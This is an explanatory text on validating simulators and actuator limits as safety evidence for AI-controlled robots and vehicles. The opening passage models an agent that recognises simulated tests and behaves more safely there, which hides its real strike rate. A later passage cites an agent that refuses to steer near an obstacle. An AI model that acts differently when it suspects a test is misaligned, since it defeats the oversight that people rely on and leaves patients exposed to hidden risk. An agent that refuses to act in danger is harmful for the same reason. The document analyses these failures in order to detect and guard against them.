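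A system's behaviour can depend on features of the simulator without any intention to deceive. Octo-Base depended on the colours of the robot arm and failed when the simulated colours were wrong. Li, Hsu and colleagues also mention earlier research suggesting that robots trained to navigate in a simulator may exploit its flaws. A planner that responds to signs of a test also depends on a feature of the simulator, but the error is harder to notice because it makes the test results look better.

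Suppose the agent recognises a fraction q of simulated runs, and strikes someone in a fraction s of those. In the other simulated runs, it strikes someone at the real rate r. Then

simulated failure rate = q × s + (1 − q) × r

If the agent recognises 90% of the runs and never strikes anyone in those, a real failure rate of 2% appears as 0.2% in simulation. The developer would have a 13.5% chance of seeing no strikes in 1,000 runs. The usual upper bound of 0.3% on the simulated rate would allow a real rate of up to

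0.3% / (1 − 0.9) = 3%

or six strikes a day. If the agent recognised every test, clean runs would place no limit on the real rate, however many the developer added.

The developer usually doesn't know q. The planner may write in its reasoning that a scenario looks artificial, but it could also respond to the signs of a test without mentioning them. The developer can check more directly by running each scenario twice, once with those signs and once with as many of them removed as possible. If the arm takes more risks in the second version, the developer knows that the original results were too favourable. If the results don't differ, the agent may still have recognised both versions as tests. Near misses are useful in this comparison because strikes may be too rare to show a difference.

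A physical laboratory with crash-test dummies and a technician beside an emergency stop button also looks like a test, so moving there doesn't remove the problem. To get closer to normal use, the developer can record supervised errands on the ward and compare the arm's speed and distance from people with the same measurements from matching simulated errands.

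## How can a simulator be shown to be good enough for safety evidence?

A simulator is good enough for safety evidence when its errors are too small to change the decision that depends on it. If its prediction of where the robot arm stops is off by ten centimetres, it can still show that the arm stays out of the corridor, but not that the arm stops five centimetres short of a patient's hand. The developer therefore has to specify what the simulator will be used for before testing it. For example, it might be used to estimate how often the arm comes within 20 centimetres of a person while fetching things on a ward.

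### From single parts to whole errands

Single components are the easiest to compare. The developer can measure how far the real arm travels after a stop command, how late the camera images arrive and how often the camera detects a hand, then compare each measurement with the simulator's figure. The measurements should cover the whole range of use, because errors that cancel out at one speed may not cancel out at another.

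A simulator can be inaccurate even if each of its components is accurate. For example, if one computer both detects people and checks motions, a crowded room may slow down both jobs at once, and a simulator that gives each job its usual delay won't reproduce this. So the developer also has to run whole errands from the same starting positions in the simulator and the real world, and compare the paths and timing.

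Even a close match between the simulated and real paths over whole errands may reveal little about safety, because the arm spends most of its time far from anyone. The simulated path could be within a centimetre of the real one for 58 seconds, but ten centimetres off for the two seconds when the arm passes someone's hand. The most important comparison is therefore between the simulated and real values of the safety measure, here the arm's closest distance to a person.

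The developer should set a tolerance for each comparison before seeing the results, based on the decision the simulation will inform. Suppose the guard keeps a margin of 20 centimetres, and the developer can allow simulator error to use up five of them. In ten test stops, the real arm travels one centimetre further than the simulated one on average, with a standard deviation of six centimetres. The 95% interval for the average difference runs from −3.3 to 5.3 centimetres. The simulator hasn't passed, because the interval includes errors above the tolerance, even though it also includes zero and the developer could report "no significant difference". With the same average and spread over 40 stops, the interval would be −0.9 to 2.9 centimetres, and the simulator would pass. But if the differences are normally distributed, the real arm would still travel over five centimetres further than the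 simulated one in about a quarter of stops, so the developer also needs a limit on how often that may happen.

The simulator must also be tested on stops that were not used to tune it. If a developer adjusts the simulated brakes until they reproduce 40 recorded stops, the match shows only that the brakes can be made to fit those 40.

A simulator can look realistic and still be poor at predicting real performance. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) copied a real robot arm and its surroundings into a simulator, using the texture of the real table and a 3D scan of the background. A control model then had to put various objects into a box. Across four starting positions for the objects, simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.59. Without the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05, although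 the picture was just as realistic. The simulated scores showed which position was hard, but they didn't predict which objects would cause trouble in the other three.

### Correcting the simulator with paired tests

If a developer can measure a simulator's errors, they can correct its answer instead of rejecting it. This works best for a failure that is common enough to count, such as coming within 20 centimetres of a person. The developer simulates a large number of errands, picks n of them at random and repeats those on the physical arm. Let F be 1 if a simulated errand contains a failure and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be the same for the physical errand. The corrected estimate of the real failure rate is

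mean of F over all simulated errands + mean of (Y − F) over the n pairs

The second part is the simulator's average error. In expectation, the simulated results cancel:

E[F] + E[Y] − E[F] = E[Y]

The estimate is therefore right on average however wrong the simulator is, provided that the pairs are a random sample of the errands.

Suppose a simulated arm fails in 15% of 100,000 errands. The developer repeats 100 of those errands with a physical arm, which fails in 22 of them, while the simulated arm failed in 17. The estimated physical failure rate is 15% + (22% − 17%), or 20%. This is lower than the 22% measured physically because the 100 errands were slightly harder than average, judging by the simulated arm's failure rate on them.

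With unlimited simulated errands, all the remaining uncertainty comes from the pairs. The variance of the estimate is

(Var Y + Var F − 2 Cov(Y, F)) / n

With 100 pairs, a 20% failure rate in both the simulator and the physical world, and a correlation of 0.8 between paired results, the simulated and physical results disagree in about six errands out of 100. The standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/100), or 4.0 percentage points, for the physical runs alone and 2.5 points for the corrected estimate. If the correlation were only 0.3, the corrected estimate's standard error would be 4.7 points, and the developer would have done better without the simulator.

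Applying only part of the correction avoids that loss. In the control-variate form, the estimate is

mean of Y over the pairs − β × (mean of F over the pairs − mean of F over all simulated errands)

Setting β to 1 gives the formula above, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulator. The best value is Cov(Y, F)/Var F, which leaves a variance of

(1 − ρ²) × Var Y / n

where ρ is the correlation. At 0.8, the standard error shrinks by a factor of √(1 − 0.64), or 0.6, so it falls from 4.0 to 2.4 points. The developer would need about 278 physical errands to get the same precision without a simulator. Most of the gain comes early, since 900 simulated errands beyond the 100 in the pairs already bring the standard error down to 2.6 points.

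### How many physical tests this saves

Badithela and colleagues used the plain correction, with β equal to 1, on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. A program turned one photograph of each object into a 3D model, so the simulated arm could try to pick up the same objects as the real one. The researchers scored each attempt from 0 for no grasp to 1 for a completed task, with partial credit in between. They tested a small control model trained only to put a tomato on a plate, and π0, a general-purpose control model fine-tuned on seven objects.

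*Sim2Val* (2025) applied the control-variate form to a self-driving car, pairing real driving logs with runs in a simulator that reconstructs scenes with neural networks.

| Test | Correlation of paired results | Pairs | Physical tests saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, small model | 0.72 | 60 | Over 25% |
| Robot arm, π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 60 | Over 20% |
| Robot arm, π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 60 | None |
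| Car at intersections, closest distance | Above 0.9 | 138 | 83% (138 instead of 807) |

The car's result has limited use as safety evidence because it concerns an average distance. A car that usually keeps well clear of others but occasionally hits one can still have a good average.

The savings in physical robot tests are smaller than the control-variate formula suggests. With the best β and unlimited simulated runs, the share of physical tests saved is ρ², which is 52% for a correlation of 0.72. Badithela and colleagues saved about half as much, partly because they fixed β at 1 and partly because they used wider intervals that are valid for any number of tests. A separate experiment supports their use of wider intervals. They let one simulator stand in for reality so that they could check the intervals against a known answer, and the control-variate intervals became less reliable as they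 added simulated runs. Those intervals depend on a variance estimated from the pairs, and that estimate can be too low when there are few pairs.

A developer may not know in advance whether the simulator will help. Calculating one interval with it and one without, then reporting the narrower, would raise the risk of error above the stated level. Badithela and colleagues offer a version that divides the permitted error between the two intervals, with three quarters for the one that combines simulation and physical tests and one quarter for the one that uses physical tests alone.

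Their guarantee also requires the extra simulated objects to resemble the real ones. No large collection of household objects with matching 3D models exists, so they took more than 2,100 models from a library and removed the kinds that had no physical counterpart. If the remaining simulated objects are easier to grasp than the real ones, the estimated score will be too high.

### When nothing fails

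All of these savings depend on having failures to compare. If no failures occur in any simulated errand or any pair, the corrected estimate is a failure rate of 0% with a standard error of zero. That certainty would be absurd after 100 physical errands, so the developer needs an upper bound on the failure rate instead.

The real failure rate is at most the simulated rate plus the rate of errands that are safe in simulation but unsafe in reality. Suppose the developer has 1,000 clean simulated runs and 100 clean pairs. Each term needs its own bound, and allowing a 2.5% risk of error for each keeps the total risk at 5%:

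simulated failure rate: 1 − 0.025^(1/1,000) = 0.37%

safe in simulation but unsafe in reality: 1 − 0.025^(1/100) = 3.62%

The sum is about 4.0%. The 100 physical runs alone give an upper bound of 3.0%, so adding the simulator makes the bound worse. Even an unlimited number of clean simulated runs would only lower it to 3.0%.

Waiting for failures to appear doesn't help much either. Suppose the physical arm strikes someone in one errand out of 10,000, and the paired simulated and physical results have a correlation of 0.8. To get a standard error of 30% of that rate, the developer would need about 40,000 pairs, compared with 111,000 physical runs without a simulator. Those pairs would still take 200 days of errands, and they would contain only about four real strikes, too few to show that the correlation is 0.8.

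To get an upper bound below 3.0%, the developer has to assume something that the 100 pairs don't show, such as that an errand with plenty of clearance in simulation never ends in a strike. If the simulated arm comes within ten centimetres of someone in 5% of errands, the developer can then run all 100 physical tests on those errands. If none ends in a strike, the upper bound is 3.0% for those errands and 0.15% for all errands. This assumption is hard to check, though. Fremont and colleagues ran five track tests of scenarios that were clearly safe in simulation. None was unsafe, but five safe runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

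The developer could instead assume how the simulator's errors are distributed. Suppose the difference between the simulated and physical arms' closest distances averages zero, with a standard deviation of one centimetre. If the differences follow a normal curve, the physical arm comes more than five centimetres closer than the simulated one in only about three errands in ten million. The developer could then count every simulated approach within five centimetres as a strike and almost ignore any larger errors. Without the assumption of a normal curve, the same average and standard deviation allow such errors in up to one errand in 26. A hundred pairs can give a fair estimate of the average and standard deviation, but not of how often extreme errors occur. A camera that fails to detect a hand would produce the kind of large, rare error that a normal curve leaves out.

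Separate evidence, such as measurements of the brakes or a proof that the guard reacts within a fixed time, can make such assumptions more credible. Conservative Bayesian inference can then turn an assessor's confidence in them into a bound on the failure rate.

### The UN rules on automated driving

Regulators have started to examine simulators as well as the vehicles tested in them. EU law includes criteria for assessing validation results from virtual toolchains. In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules approved two texts on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which share a technical basis but differ in legal force.

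In early December 2026, Regulation No. 185 was legally still a draft. The United Nations (2026) notice to the participating countries is dated 30 July. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of those countries object within six months of the notification, a period that ends in late January 2027. If adopted, it enters into force the same day, except in countries that have objected or said they won't apply it from then. UN News reported in June that the new rules should enter into force in about a month, which doesn't fit the timetable for this regulation.

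Global Technical Regulation No. 26 needed only a favourable vote to be established. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, each participating country is then expected to start incorporating all or part of such a text into its own rules, and must explain in writing if it decides it can't. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes these regulations as non-binding templates. The United States and China take part in this system. The US agency is collecting comments on voluntary guidance until July 2027, while China has told the UN working group that its national regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions.

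Both texts require virtual, track and real-world testing. The draft global regulation, as summarised in Elliot London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, required manufacturers to document each toolchain's assumptions, sources of uncertainty and numerical errors, and to explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results. Simulator quality had to be proportionate to the risk, but the draft set no minimum level of realism. London, who works for the driving simulator company rFpro, concludes that high-stakes decisions call for the most accurate simulation available. For a stated use, though, a simulator with basic graphics and small, measured braking errors provides better evidence than a visually impressive one whose braking has not been checked.

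Having no fixed accuracy threshold is consistent with validating a simulator for a stated use, but it leaves much to the assessor. According to minutes quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a co-chair explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

The regulation also covers coverage, which Sifakis considers the basis that the industry's safety claims lack. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes paragraphs that require manufacturers to state the metrics and targets they used to judge "reasonable" coverage of the conditions in which the car may drive. Assessors then check whether the virtual, track and real-world results together cover enough to support the safety claims. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it stands to gain from a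 strict reading. Under the quoted paragraphs, the manufacturer proposes the metric, so two manufacturers could both report 95% coverage and mean different things.

An assessor can reduce this problem by choosing some of the tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Approval of the manufacturer's test scenarios* (2026) summarises a proposal from the engineering body SAE that would let assessors request scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence, or variations on tested ones, within the simulator's limits. These scenarios would serve the same purpose as held-out seeds.

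The details are still changing. Working papers collected by GlobalAutoRegs show that officials planned to adopt a guidance document in March 2027 and to keep working on simulator credibility after that. In one paper, the UK lists requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching instructions for assessors. In another, Japan raises concerns about systems in which a single AI model does all the driving, including that their behaviour is hard to reproduce and the cause of an accident is hard to find.

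### Qualifying a simulator under ISO/PAS 34506

ISO/PAS 34506:2026, a specification published in November 2026, gives manufacturers and authorities a common method for judging simulators. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that the specification qualifies a simulator based on its performance, its development process and how people use it.

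A simulator's performance alone isn't enough. Suppose the simulated robot arm matches the real one in 100 paired errands. If a programmer then changes how the simulator calculates contact, the match may no longer hold, so an assessor needs to know how the team controls and retests changes. If those 100 errands involved only adults, a test with simulated toddlers goes beyond what the team has checked, even though the program is the same.

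The specification supports the evidence for approval under Regulation No. 185 but doesn't replace the regulation's requirements. Even with a qualified simulator, 100 clean pairs are still consistent with a real failure rate of 3.0%. But qualification can give an assessor better reasons to accept an assumption about the size of the simulator's errors. The specification covers road vehicles, and its principles are meant to extend to ships and aircraft, so a hospital robot would need its own version.

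### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of claims, the evidence for them and the reasoning that connects the two. Inside Global Tech explains that the UN rules require a manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

Different kinds of runs support different parts of the argument, so the developer can't add them together. For example, 1,000 simulated errands, 100 in a laboratory and 50 on the ward don't make 1,150 tests of the same thing.

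| Evidence | For a car | For the robot arm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Many traffic situations, including dangerous ones | Many errands, including falls and sudden reaches | Whether the physical machine behaves the same way |
| Controlled physical tests | Test track | Laboratory with dummies | How often each situation occurs in use |
| Trials in real surroundings | Public roads | Supervised errands on the ward | Rare events |
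| Data from service | Monitoring after approval | Logs of everyday errands | Behaviour after the next change |

Suppose a search in simulation finds that the arm has trouble when someone reaches across its path. The developer improves the arm, then stages this kind of reach 300 times in the laboratory with a dummy, varying it as much as people do. If the arm never strikes the dummy, the upper bound on its strike rate in errands where someone reaches across is 1%. Recordings from the ward show that this happens in 2% of errands. Multiplying the two percentages gives an upper bound for this hazard of about one strike in 5,000 errands, or one every 25 days at 200 errands a day. The developer might not have known to stage this reach without the simulation, and needed the recordings to convert the 1% into a rate for daily use.

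This reasoning covers one hazard. The developer needs a similar argument for each of the others, and an argument that the list of hazards is complete, which is usually the weakest part of the case. The 2% is also an estimate and may rise as people get used to the arm.

Service data can test the whole argument. A month of 6,000 errands without a strike gives an upper bound of 0.05% on the strike rate per errand, far lower than any realistic number of paired tests could give. But the people on the ward bear the risk while the developer collects this evidence, so the argument must already be strong enough to justify starting, perhaps with slow, supervised errands.

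Near misses give earlier warning than crashes. A European Commission paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs describes a test of possible warning signs on driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means that it would rank a crash as riskier than a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

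The same records show whether the simulator is still accurate. Suppose the corrected estimate was that the arm comes within 20 centimetres of someone in 20% of errands. The developer should then expect about 200 such approaches in the first 1,000 errands on the ward. If the logs show 300, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, even allowing for the estimate's standard error of 2.4 points, and the developer should stop relying on the simulated results until somebody has found the cause.

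## Can limits at the actuator keep a physical agent safe?

Limits at the actuator can hold a machine to a maximum speed, force or range of movement, but an action within those limits can still do harm. If the motor drives cap the robot arm's gripper at 0.25 metres per second, it can't hit anyone faster than that, whatever command the language model sends, but it can still spill a drink on someone's laptop.

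An instruction passes through several layers before anything moves, and actuator limits come near the end:

| Layer | What it does for the arm | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Proposes a way to fetch the mug | The instruction and camera images |
| Guard | Checks the proposed motion and can block it | A map, people's positions and written rules |
| Motion controller | Turns the motion into commands for each joint | Joint positions and speeds |
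| Safety-rated drive function | Stops a motor that exceeds its limit | The motor's measured speed or position |
| Mechanical stop | Prevents a joint from turning too far | A piece of metal |

The lower layers use less information, so fewer errors can affect them and engineers can test them more thoroughly. But they also lack the information needed to detect most kinds of harm. For example, a mechanical stop works in the dark, but it limits an arm's movement in the same way whether the arm is holding a sponge or a knife.

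### Why a drive limit holds for any command

A drive limit compares the motor's measured speed with a set maximum. If the speed is too high, the drive stops the motor, whether the cause is the language model, a bug in the motion controller or an intruder on the network. Unlike a guard, the limit doesn't evaluate what the planner proposes, so engineers can test the drive without the language model, and their results still apply after the developer replaces the model.

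Complete mediation is also easier to achieve at the drive. The motor gets its current only from the drive, so every command to the motor must pass through it, including those from a technician's handheld controller.

The limit must keep working when the layers above it fail, so it needs to be independent of them. If it shares a power supply with the planner's computer, a voltage drop could disable both. Engineers therefore design the circuit so that the motor stops if the limit loses power.

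A limit can also fail, less obviously, when it shares a sensor with the motion controller. Suppose both read the same encoder, a sensor that measures how fast a joint turns, and the encoder slips and reports half the true speed. A controller aiming for 0.25 metres per second will then move the gripper at 0.5, while the limit reads 0.25 and does nothing. A second encoder would reveal the mismatch.

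Enforcing the limit on a separate processor prevents an overloaded planner from delaying it. NVIDIA's product brief for its IGX Thor robot computer, for example, describes an independent microcontroller outside the main AI module that monitors faults and triggers safety responses.

The agent must also be unable to change the limit. Even a drive that always enforces a limit of 0.25 metres per second gives little protection if a software update can raise the limit to 2.5. According to ANSI, the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-1:2025 calls for a mode selector that locks in each position, such as a key switch, or another restriction such as an access code. A key switch is safer with a language-model agent because the agent might find an access code in a file. The Robot Report notes that the 2025 revision also added cybersecurity requirements where they affect robot safety.

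### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, is the classic case of software replacing hardware protection. It treated patients with either a weak electron beam or X-rays, which it produced by firing a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target. If the strong beam fired without the right equipment in its path, the patient received a massive overdose. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied largely on software. Between 1985 and 1987 it overdosed six patients, at least three of whom died as a result.

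In a 1993 investigation, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner described the software faults behind the radiation overdoses from the Therac-25 therapy machine. An operator who corrected the type of treatment within about eight seconds could leave the machine with mismatched settings. In a separate fault, the program skipped a check of the equipment's position whenever a counter returned to zero, which happened on every 256th pass through part of the code. If an operator pressed the "set" button at a random moment in each trial, 100 trials would have a 68% chance of missing this fault.

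The Therac-20's software contained the first of these faults too, but its hardware blocked the beam, so the fault only blew fuses. The manufacturer's safety analysis of the Therac-25 had left out programming errors. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the figure.

A robot arm whose only speed limit is in the motion controller has the same weakness, because one programming fault could both make the arm move too fast and disable the limit.

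### Safety functions in the drive

IEC 61800-5-2, an international standard for motor drives, defines safety functions. The most basic is safe torque off, which prevents the drive from supplying the current the motor needs to produce torque. A hardware circuit usually performs this function.

Safely limited speed builds on this. ABB's *Typical safety functions* explains that the drive monitors the motor's speed and stops the motor if the speed exceeds a set level. The function usually runs as software on safety-rated processors inside the drive. A variant called safe maximum speed is always active. Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, lists similar functions for position, acceleration and direction. It also lists "safely monitored" versions that report a violation without stopping the motor, so a developer who advertises safe speed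 monitoring may offer only a warning.

The motor can briefly exceed its speed limit before the drive stops it. If a fault accelerates the gripper at 5 m/s² and the drive takes 20 milliseconds to react, the gripper gains 0.1 m/s in that time. With a limit of 0.25 m/s, it could reach 0.35 m/s.

Limiting the speed of each motor also doesn't directly limit the speed of the gripper. If a shoulder joint turns at 0.25 radians per second, a gripper extended one metre from the joint moves at 0.25 metres per second. If the base also drives in the same direction at 0.5 metres per second, the gripper moves at 0.75 metres per second, even though each motor is within its own limit.

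Speed matters because stopping distance grows faster than speed. Without the safety margin, Or's formula for the distance is

vt + v²/(2a)

With a reaction time t of 0.1 seconds and a braking deceleration a of 1 m/s²:

at 0.25 m/s: 0.025 + 0.031 = 0.056 m, or about 6 cm

at 1.5 m/s: 0.15 + 1.125 = 1.275 m, or about 1.28 m

At six times the speed, the robot needs almost 23 times the distance to stop. People also move while it stops. At 0.25 metres per second, the robot takes 0.35 seconds to stop, and someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 56 centimetres in that time, so a clearance of 6 centimetres isn't enough even at the slower speed.

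Safe torque off can make the stopping distance longer, because it removes power without applying a brake. If friction alone slows the base at 0.2 m/s², it travels about 5.8 metres from 1.5 metres per second. *Safe motion standard EN 61800-5-2* therefore includes safe stop 1, which brakes the motor before removing its torque, and safe stop 2, which brakes the motor and then holds its position under power. Gravity can also move an unpowered arm. The standard recommends additional measures, such as mechanical brakes, wherever an outside force could cause movement.

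ISO 10218:2025 applies functions like these to industrial robots. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that it caps "reduced speed" at 250 millimetres per second. For robots that work without fences, the standard also limits the force and pressure of contact with a person. It distinguishes clamping a hand from pushing an arm aside, because a person can't move away from clamping. In September 2026 the EU listed both parts of the standard in its Official Journal, so a manufacturer who follows them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover.

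Much of this doesn't apply to the hospital arm, because the standard's first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes healthcare robots, service robots in places open to the public, and hazards from the movement of arms on mobile platforms. The arm's developer can use the 250-millimetre limit, but can't cite the standard as proof that the limit is adequate on a ward.

### Simplex

A drive function can stop a motor, but some machines need a more sophisticated response. The Simplex design pairs a complicated controller with a simple one that engineers trust. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes an early version. Sha (2001) proposed "using simplicity to control complexity" instead of building software in several different ways, and questioned the common belief that such variety makes software robust.

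*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes an architecture that combines a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a safe controller that can handle dangerous situations, and a monitor that determines when to switch to the safe controller. Engineers originally used this architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running. They now also use it with deep learning.

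For the robot arm, the safe controller might simply brake and hold still. The Simplex monitor has to switch to it while braking can still prevent a collision. If the base is moving at 1.5 metres per second and the monitor checks ten times a second, the base can travel 15 centimetres between checks. Its stopping distance is 1.28 metres, so the monitor must switch while an obstacle is still at least 1.43 metres away.

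### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function can slow the arm gradually as it approaches someone. Let d be the distance to the nearest person. The rule is

rate of change of d ≥ −γd

where γ, the gain, sets how cautious the arm must be. At a distance of 0.2 metres and a gain of 2 per second, the arm may approach at no more than

2 × 0.2 = 0.4 metres per second

At 0.1 metres, the cap falls to 0.2 metres per second. If the arm always obeys the rule, the distance shrinks no faster than e^(−2t), so it can approach zero but never reach it.

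Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, describe a filter that applies such rules to a neural-network flight controller. It chooses the command u that minimises

‖u_desired − u‖²

while satisfying every barrier condition. Like Park and colleagues' filter, it changes each command as little as possible. If the arm's planner asks for 0.6 metres per second at a distance of 0.2 metres, the same kind of filter would reduce it to 0.4.

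The rule is useful only if the machine can follow it. An arm moving at the speed cap must decelerate at γ²d to stay within it. At 0.2 metres that is 0.8 m/s², which the arm's brakes can manage. At one metre the rule permits 2 metres per second, and the arm would have to decelerate at 4 m/s², four times what the brakes can deliver. With these brakes, the rule works only within 25 centimetres, so the developer needs a stricter one farther out. Hobbs and colleagues describe the same problem for two aircraft that are far enough apart now but closing too fast to avoid a collision.

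People can make the rule impossible to satisfy. If someone 0.2 metres away walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, the arm would have to back away at 1.2 metres per second to comply.

| Mechanism | Usual form | Can it run on the planner's computer? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe torque off | Circuit in the drive | No |
| Safely limited speed | Safety-rated software in the drive or a separate monitor | No |
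| Simplex | Software design | Yes, unless the developer separates it |
| Control barrier function | Mathematical rule in software | Yes, unless the developer separates it |

A developer may describe a barrier function as a "hard limit" even when it runs on the same processor as the language model. The mathematics would be just as valid, but a crash could stop the barrier function along with the model.

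### What these limits miss

The drive has no information about what the gripper is holding or what lies beneath it, so the arm can pour a mug of water over a laptop at 0.1 metres per second without coming near any limit. A guard needs a rule about pouring, such as AgentSpec's, to prevent this.

Motions that are each within limits can also combine to cause harm. Suppose the arm slowly moves a patient's walking frame away from the bed to reach a mug, delivers the mug and leaves. An hour later the patient reaches for the frame and falls, even though no motor exceeded its limit.

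A wrong sensor reading affects some limits more than others. If the camera overestimates the distance to a person by 5 centimetres, the barrier function above still permits 0.1 metres per second at contact. If the camera misses the person, the barrier function doesn't slow the arm at all, but a fixed speed limit in the drive still holds. A barrier function also doesn't check whether the estimated state of the world is valid or whether local rules permit the action.

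Stopping a robot can itself be dangerous. If a robot arm has trapped someone's hand against a table, cutting the power and applying the brakes may keep the hand trapped. A humanoid robot that loses torque can fall on someone. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026) states that no published product-specific safety standard covers industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively.

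An aircraft can't stop in flight, so it needs a safe manoeuvre instead, and a fast car may need one too. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that refuses to steer as a car approaches an obstacle at high speed. They trained a guard to detect danger and choose a safer action, and tested it on language-model agents in simulated driving and shopping. The guard can account for consequences that a drive limit can't measure, but a developer has to test it as a learned component, with the uncertainty that involves.

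### Evidence for a limit

An engineer assessing a limit starts by asking how it could fail. Hobbs and colleagues use a method called systems-theoretic process analysis, which looks for four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Applied to a command that cuts the arm's power, it might find these:

| Problem with the command | Possible result |
|---|---|
| It doesn't arrive when needed | The arm keeps accelerating |
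| It arrives when it shouldn't | The arm drops a hot drink on a patient |
| It arrives at the wrong time | The arm stops after hitting someone |
| It lasts for the wrong length of time | Power returns while a hand is still in the way |

Engineers then estimate how often the hardware would fail dangerously, leaving it unable to protect anyone when needed. ISO 10218 uses performance levels (PL) from the machinery standard ISO 13849-1, or safety integrity levels (SIL) from related standards. IBF Solutions gives the default levels below, and the standards define the failure rates. A manufacturer may choose a different level if a more detailed risk assessment supports it.

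| Robot safety function | Default level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Protective stop | PL d or SIL 2 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Reduced speed | PL d or SIL 2 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Emergency stop | PL c or SIL 1 | 1 to 3 for PL c, 1 to 10 for SIL 1 |

Showing that one drive has a failure rate below one in a million hours would take about three million hours of testing without a failure, or 342 years. Engineers can instead calculate the rate from data on the drive's relays and transistors, because manufacturers use the same parts in thousands of machines.

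Suppose two separate circuits can each cut the motor's power, each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and a daily self-test finds any single failure. Both circuits would have to fail on the same day, which happens at a rate of about

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ × 24 = 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

But overheating, for example, could disable both at once. If 5% of each circuit's failures have a shared cause, these add

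0.05 × 10⁻⁵ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

The total is still within the range for PL d, but shared causes contribute about 200 times as much as separate failures. The developer would therefore gain far more by improving the separation between the circuits than by buying more reliable relays.

This calculation covers hardware that wears out or breaks at random, but not programming faults, which are present in every copy from the start. Safely limited speed usually depends on software, so the difficulties Butler and Finelli described also apply to part of the drive. For this reason, the standards also govern how engineers develop the software. IEC's *Adjustable speed electrical power drive systems* covers targets for failure rates, test planning, verification, validation and the control of later changes. A small program that compares two speeds is also much easier to check exhaustively than a language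 model.

Fault injection tests whether the protection works when something breaks. An engineer cuts the encoder cable, freezes the encoder's reading, sends the drive meaningless messages or removes power from the safety processor, then checks whether the motor stops. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real drive controls a simulated motor and arm, so the engineer can repeat faults that would damage a real machine, such as a runaway motor at full speed. The engineer still has to test stopping on the physical arm.

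These tests should measure the slowest response, not just the typical one. If a drive checks its speed 1,000 times a second and responds within 5 milliseconds in 99% of checks, it takes longer than that about ten times a second. If the agent is moving at 1.5 metres per second, a response that takes 0.3 seconds instead of 0.1 adds 30 centimetres to its stopping distance.

### What simulation can add

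The arm's 1,000 clean simulated runs don't test its drive limit. The planner may never have commanded an excessive speed. Even if it did, the simulator probably represented the limit as a line of code that replaces any higher speed with 0.25, and that code can't overheat or lose its encoder signal as a real drive can. Better images or more lifelike people would make the runs more realistic for the planner, but they wouldn't add these faults to the simulation.

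Simulation is more useful for choosing the limit's value. If the arm travels 60 metres on each of 200 daily errands, driving takes 13.3 hours a day at 0.25 metres per second and 2.2 hours at 1.5. A developer could simulate a limit that falls to 0.25 only when someone is nearby, and count how often it slows the arm unnecessarily. This design saves time but makes safety depend on detecting people, so the detector also needs safety evidence.

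*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) uses simulation in a similar way to test a Simplex design. Its monitor predicts whether a mobile robot is about to leave the region in which a trusted controller can keep it safe. In a simulation based on the same equations as the monitor, predicting one step ahead was enough. The paper then uses Gazebo, a robot simulator that includes effects missing from those equations, to find how far ahead the monitor has to predict. Experiments on a physical robot confirmed that the result was close to reality. The paper also tests the monitor with a controller that learned by imitation.

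Simulation can also estimate how often the limit will have to act. Suppose it suggests that the guard lets through one dangerously fast motion in 10,000 errands, or about seven a year. If only a yearly inspection would reveal the shared failures in the example above, the limit is out of action about 0.2% of the time. The arm would then make an unprotected fast motion about once in 60 years, or once in six years if the simulated rate is ten times too low. This estimate assumes that no single fault causes both the fast motion and the limit's failure. It also covers only speed, so it doesn't show that the laptop is safe.

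### A proposal for repeatable tests

Certification files for drives are rarely public, and small robotics laboratories often have no safety-rated hardware. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Making actuator-boundary safety claims reproducible (SSC + conformance proposal)*, suggests a way for such laboratories to publish evidence that others can check. In the proposal, a machine-readable "safety contract" states the limits, operating modes and stopping behaviour. A standard set of tests checks whether a device enforces them, including when it receives malformed messages. An "evidence pack" records the configuration, software version, results and response times, and includes a program for verifying the record.

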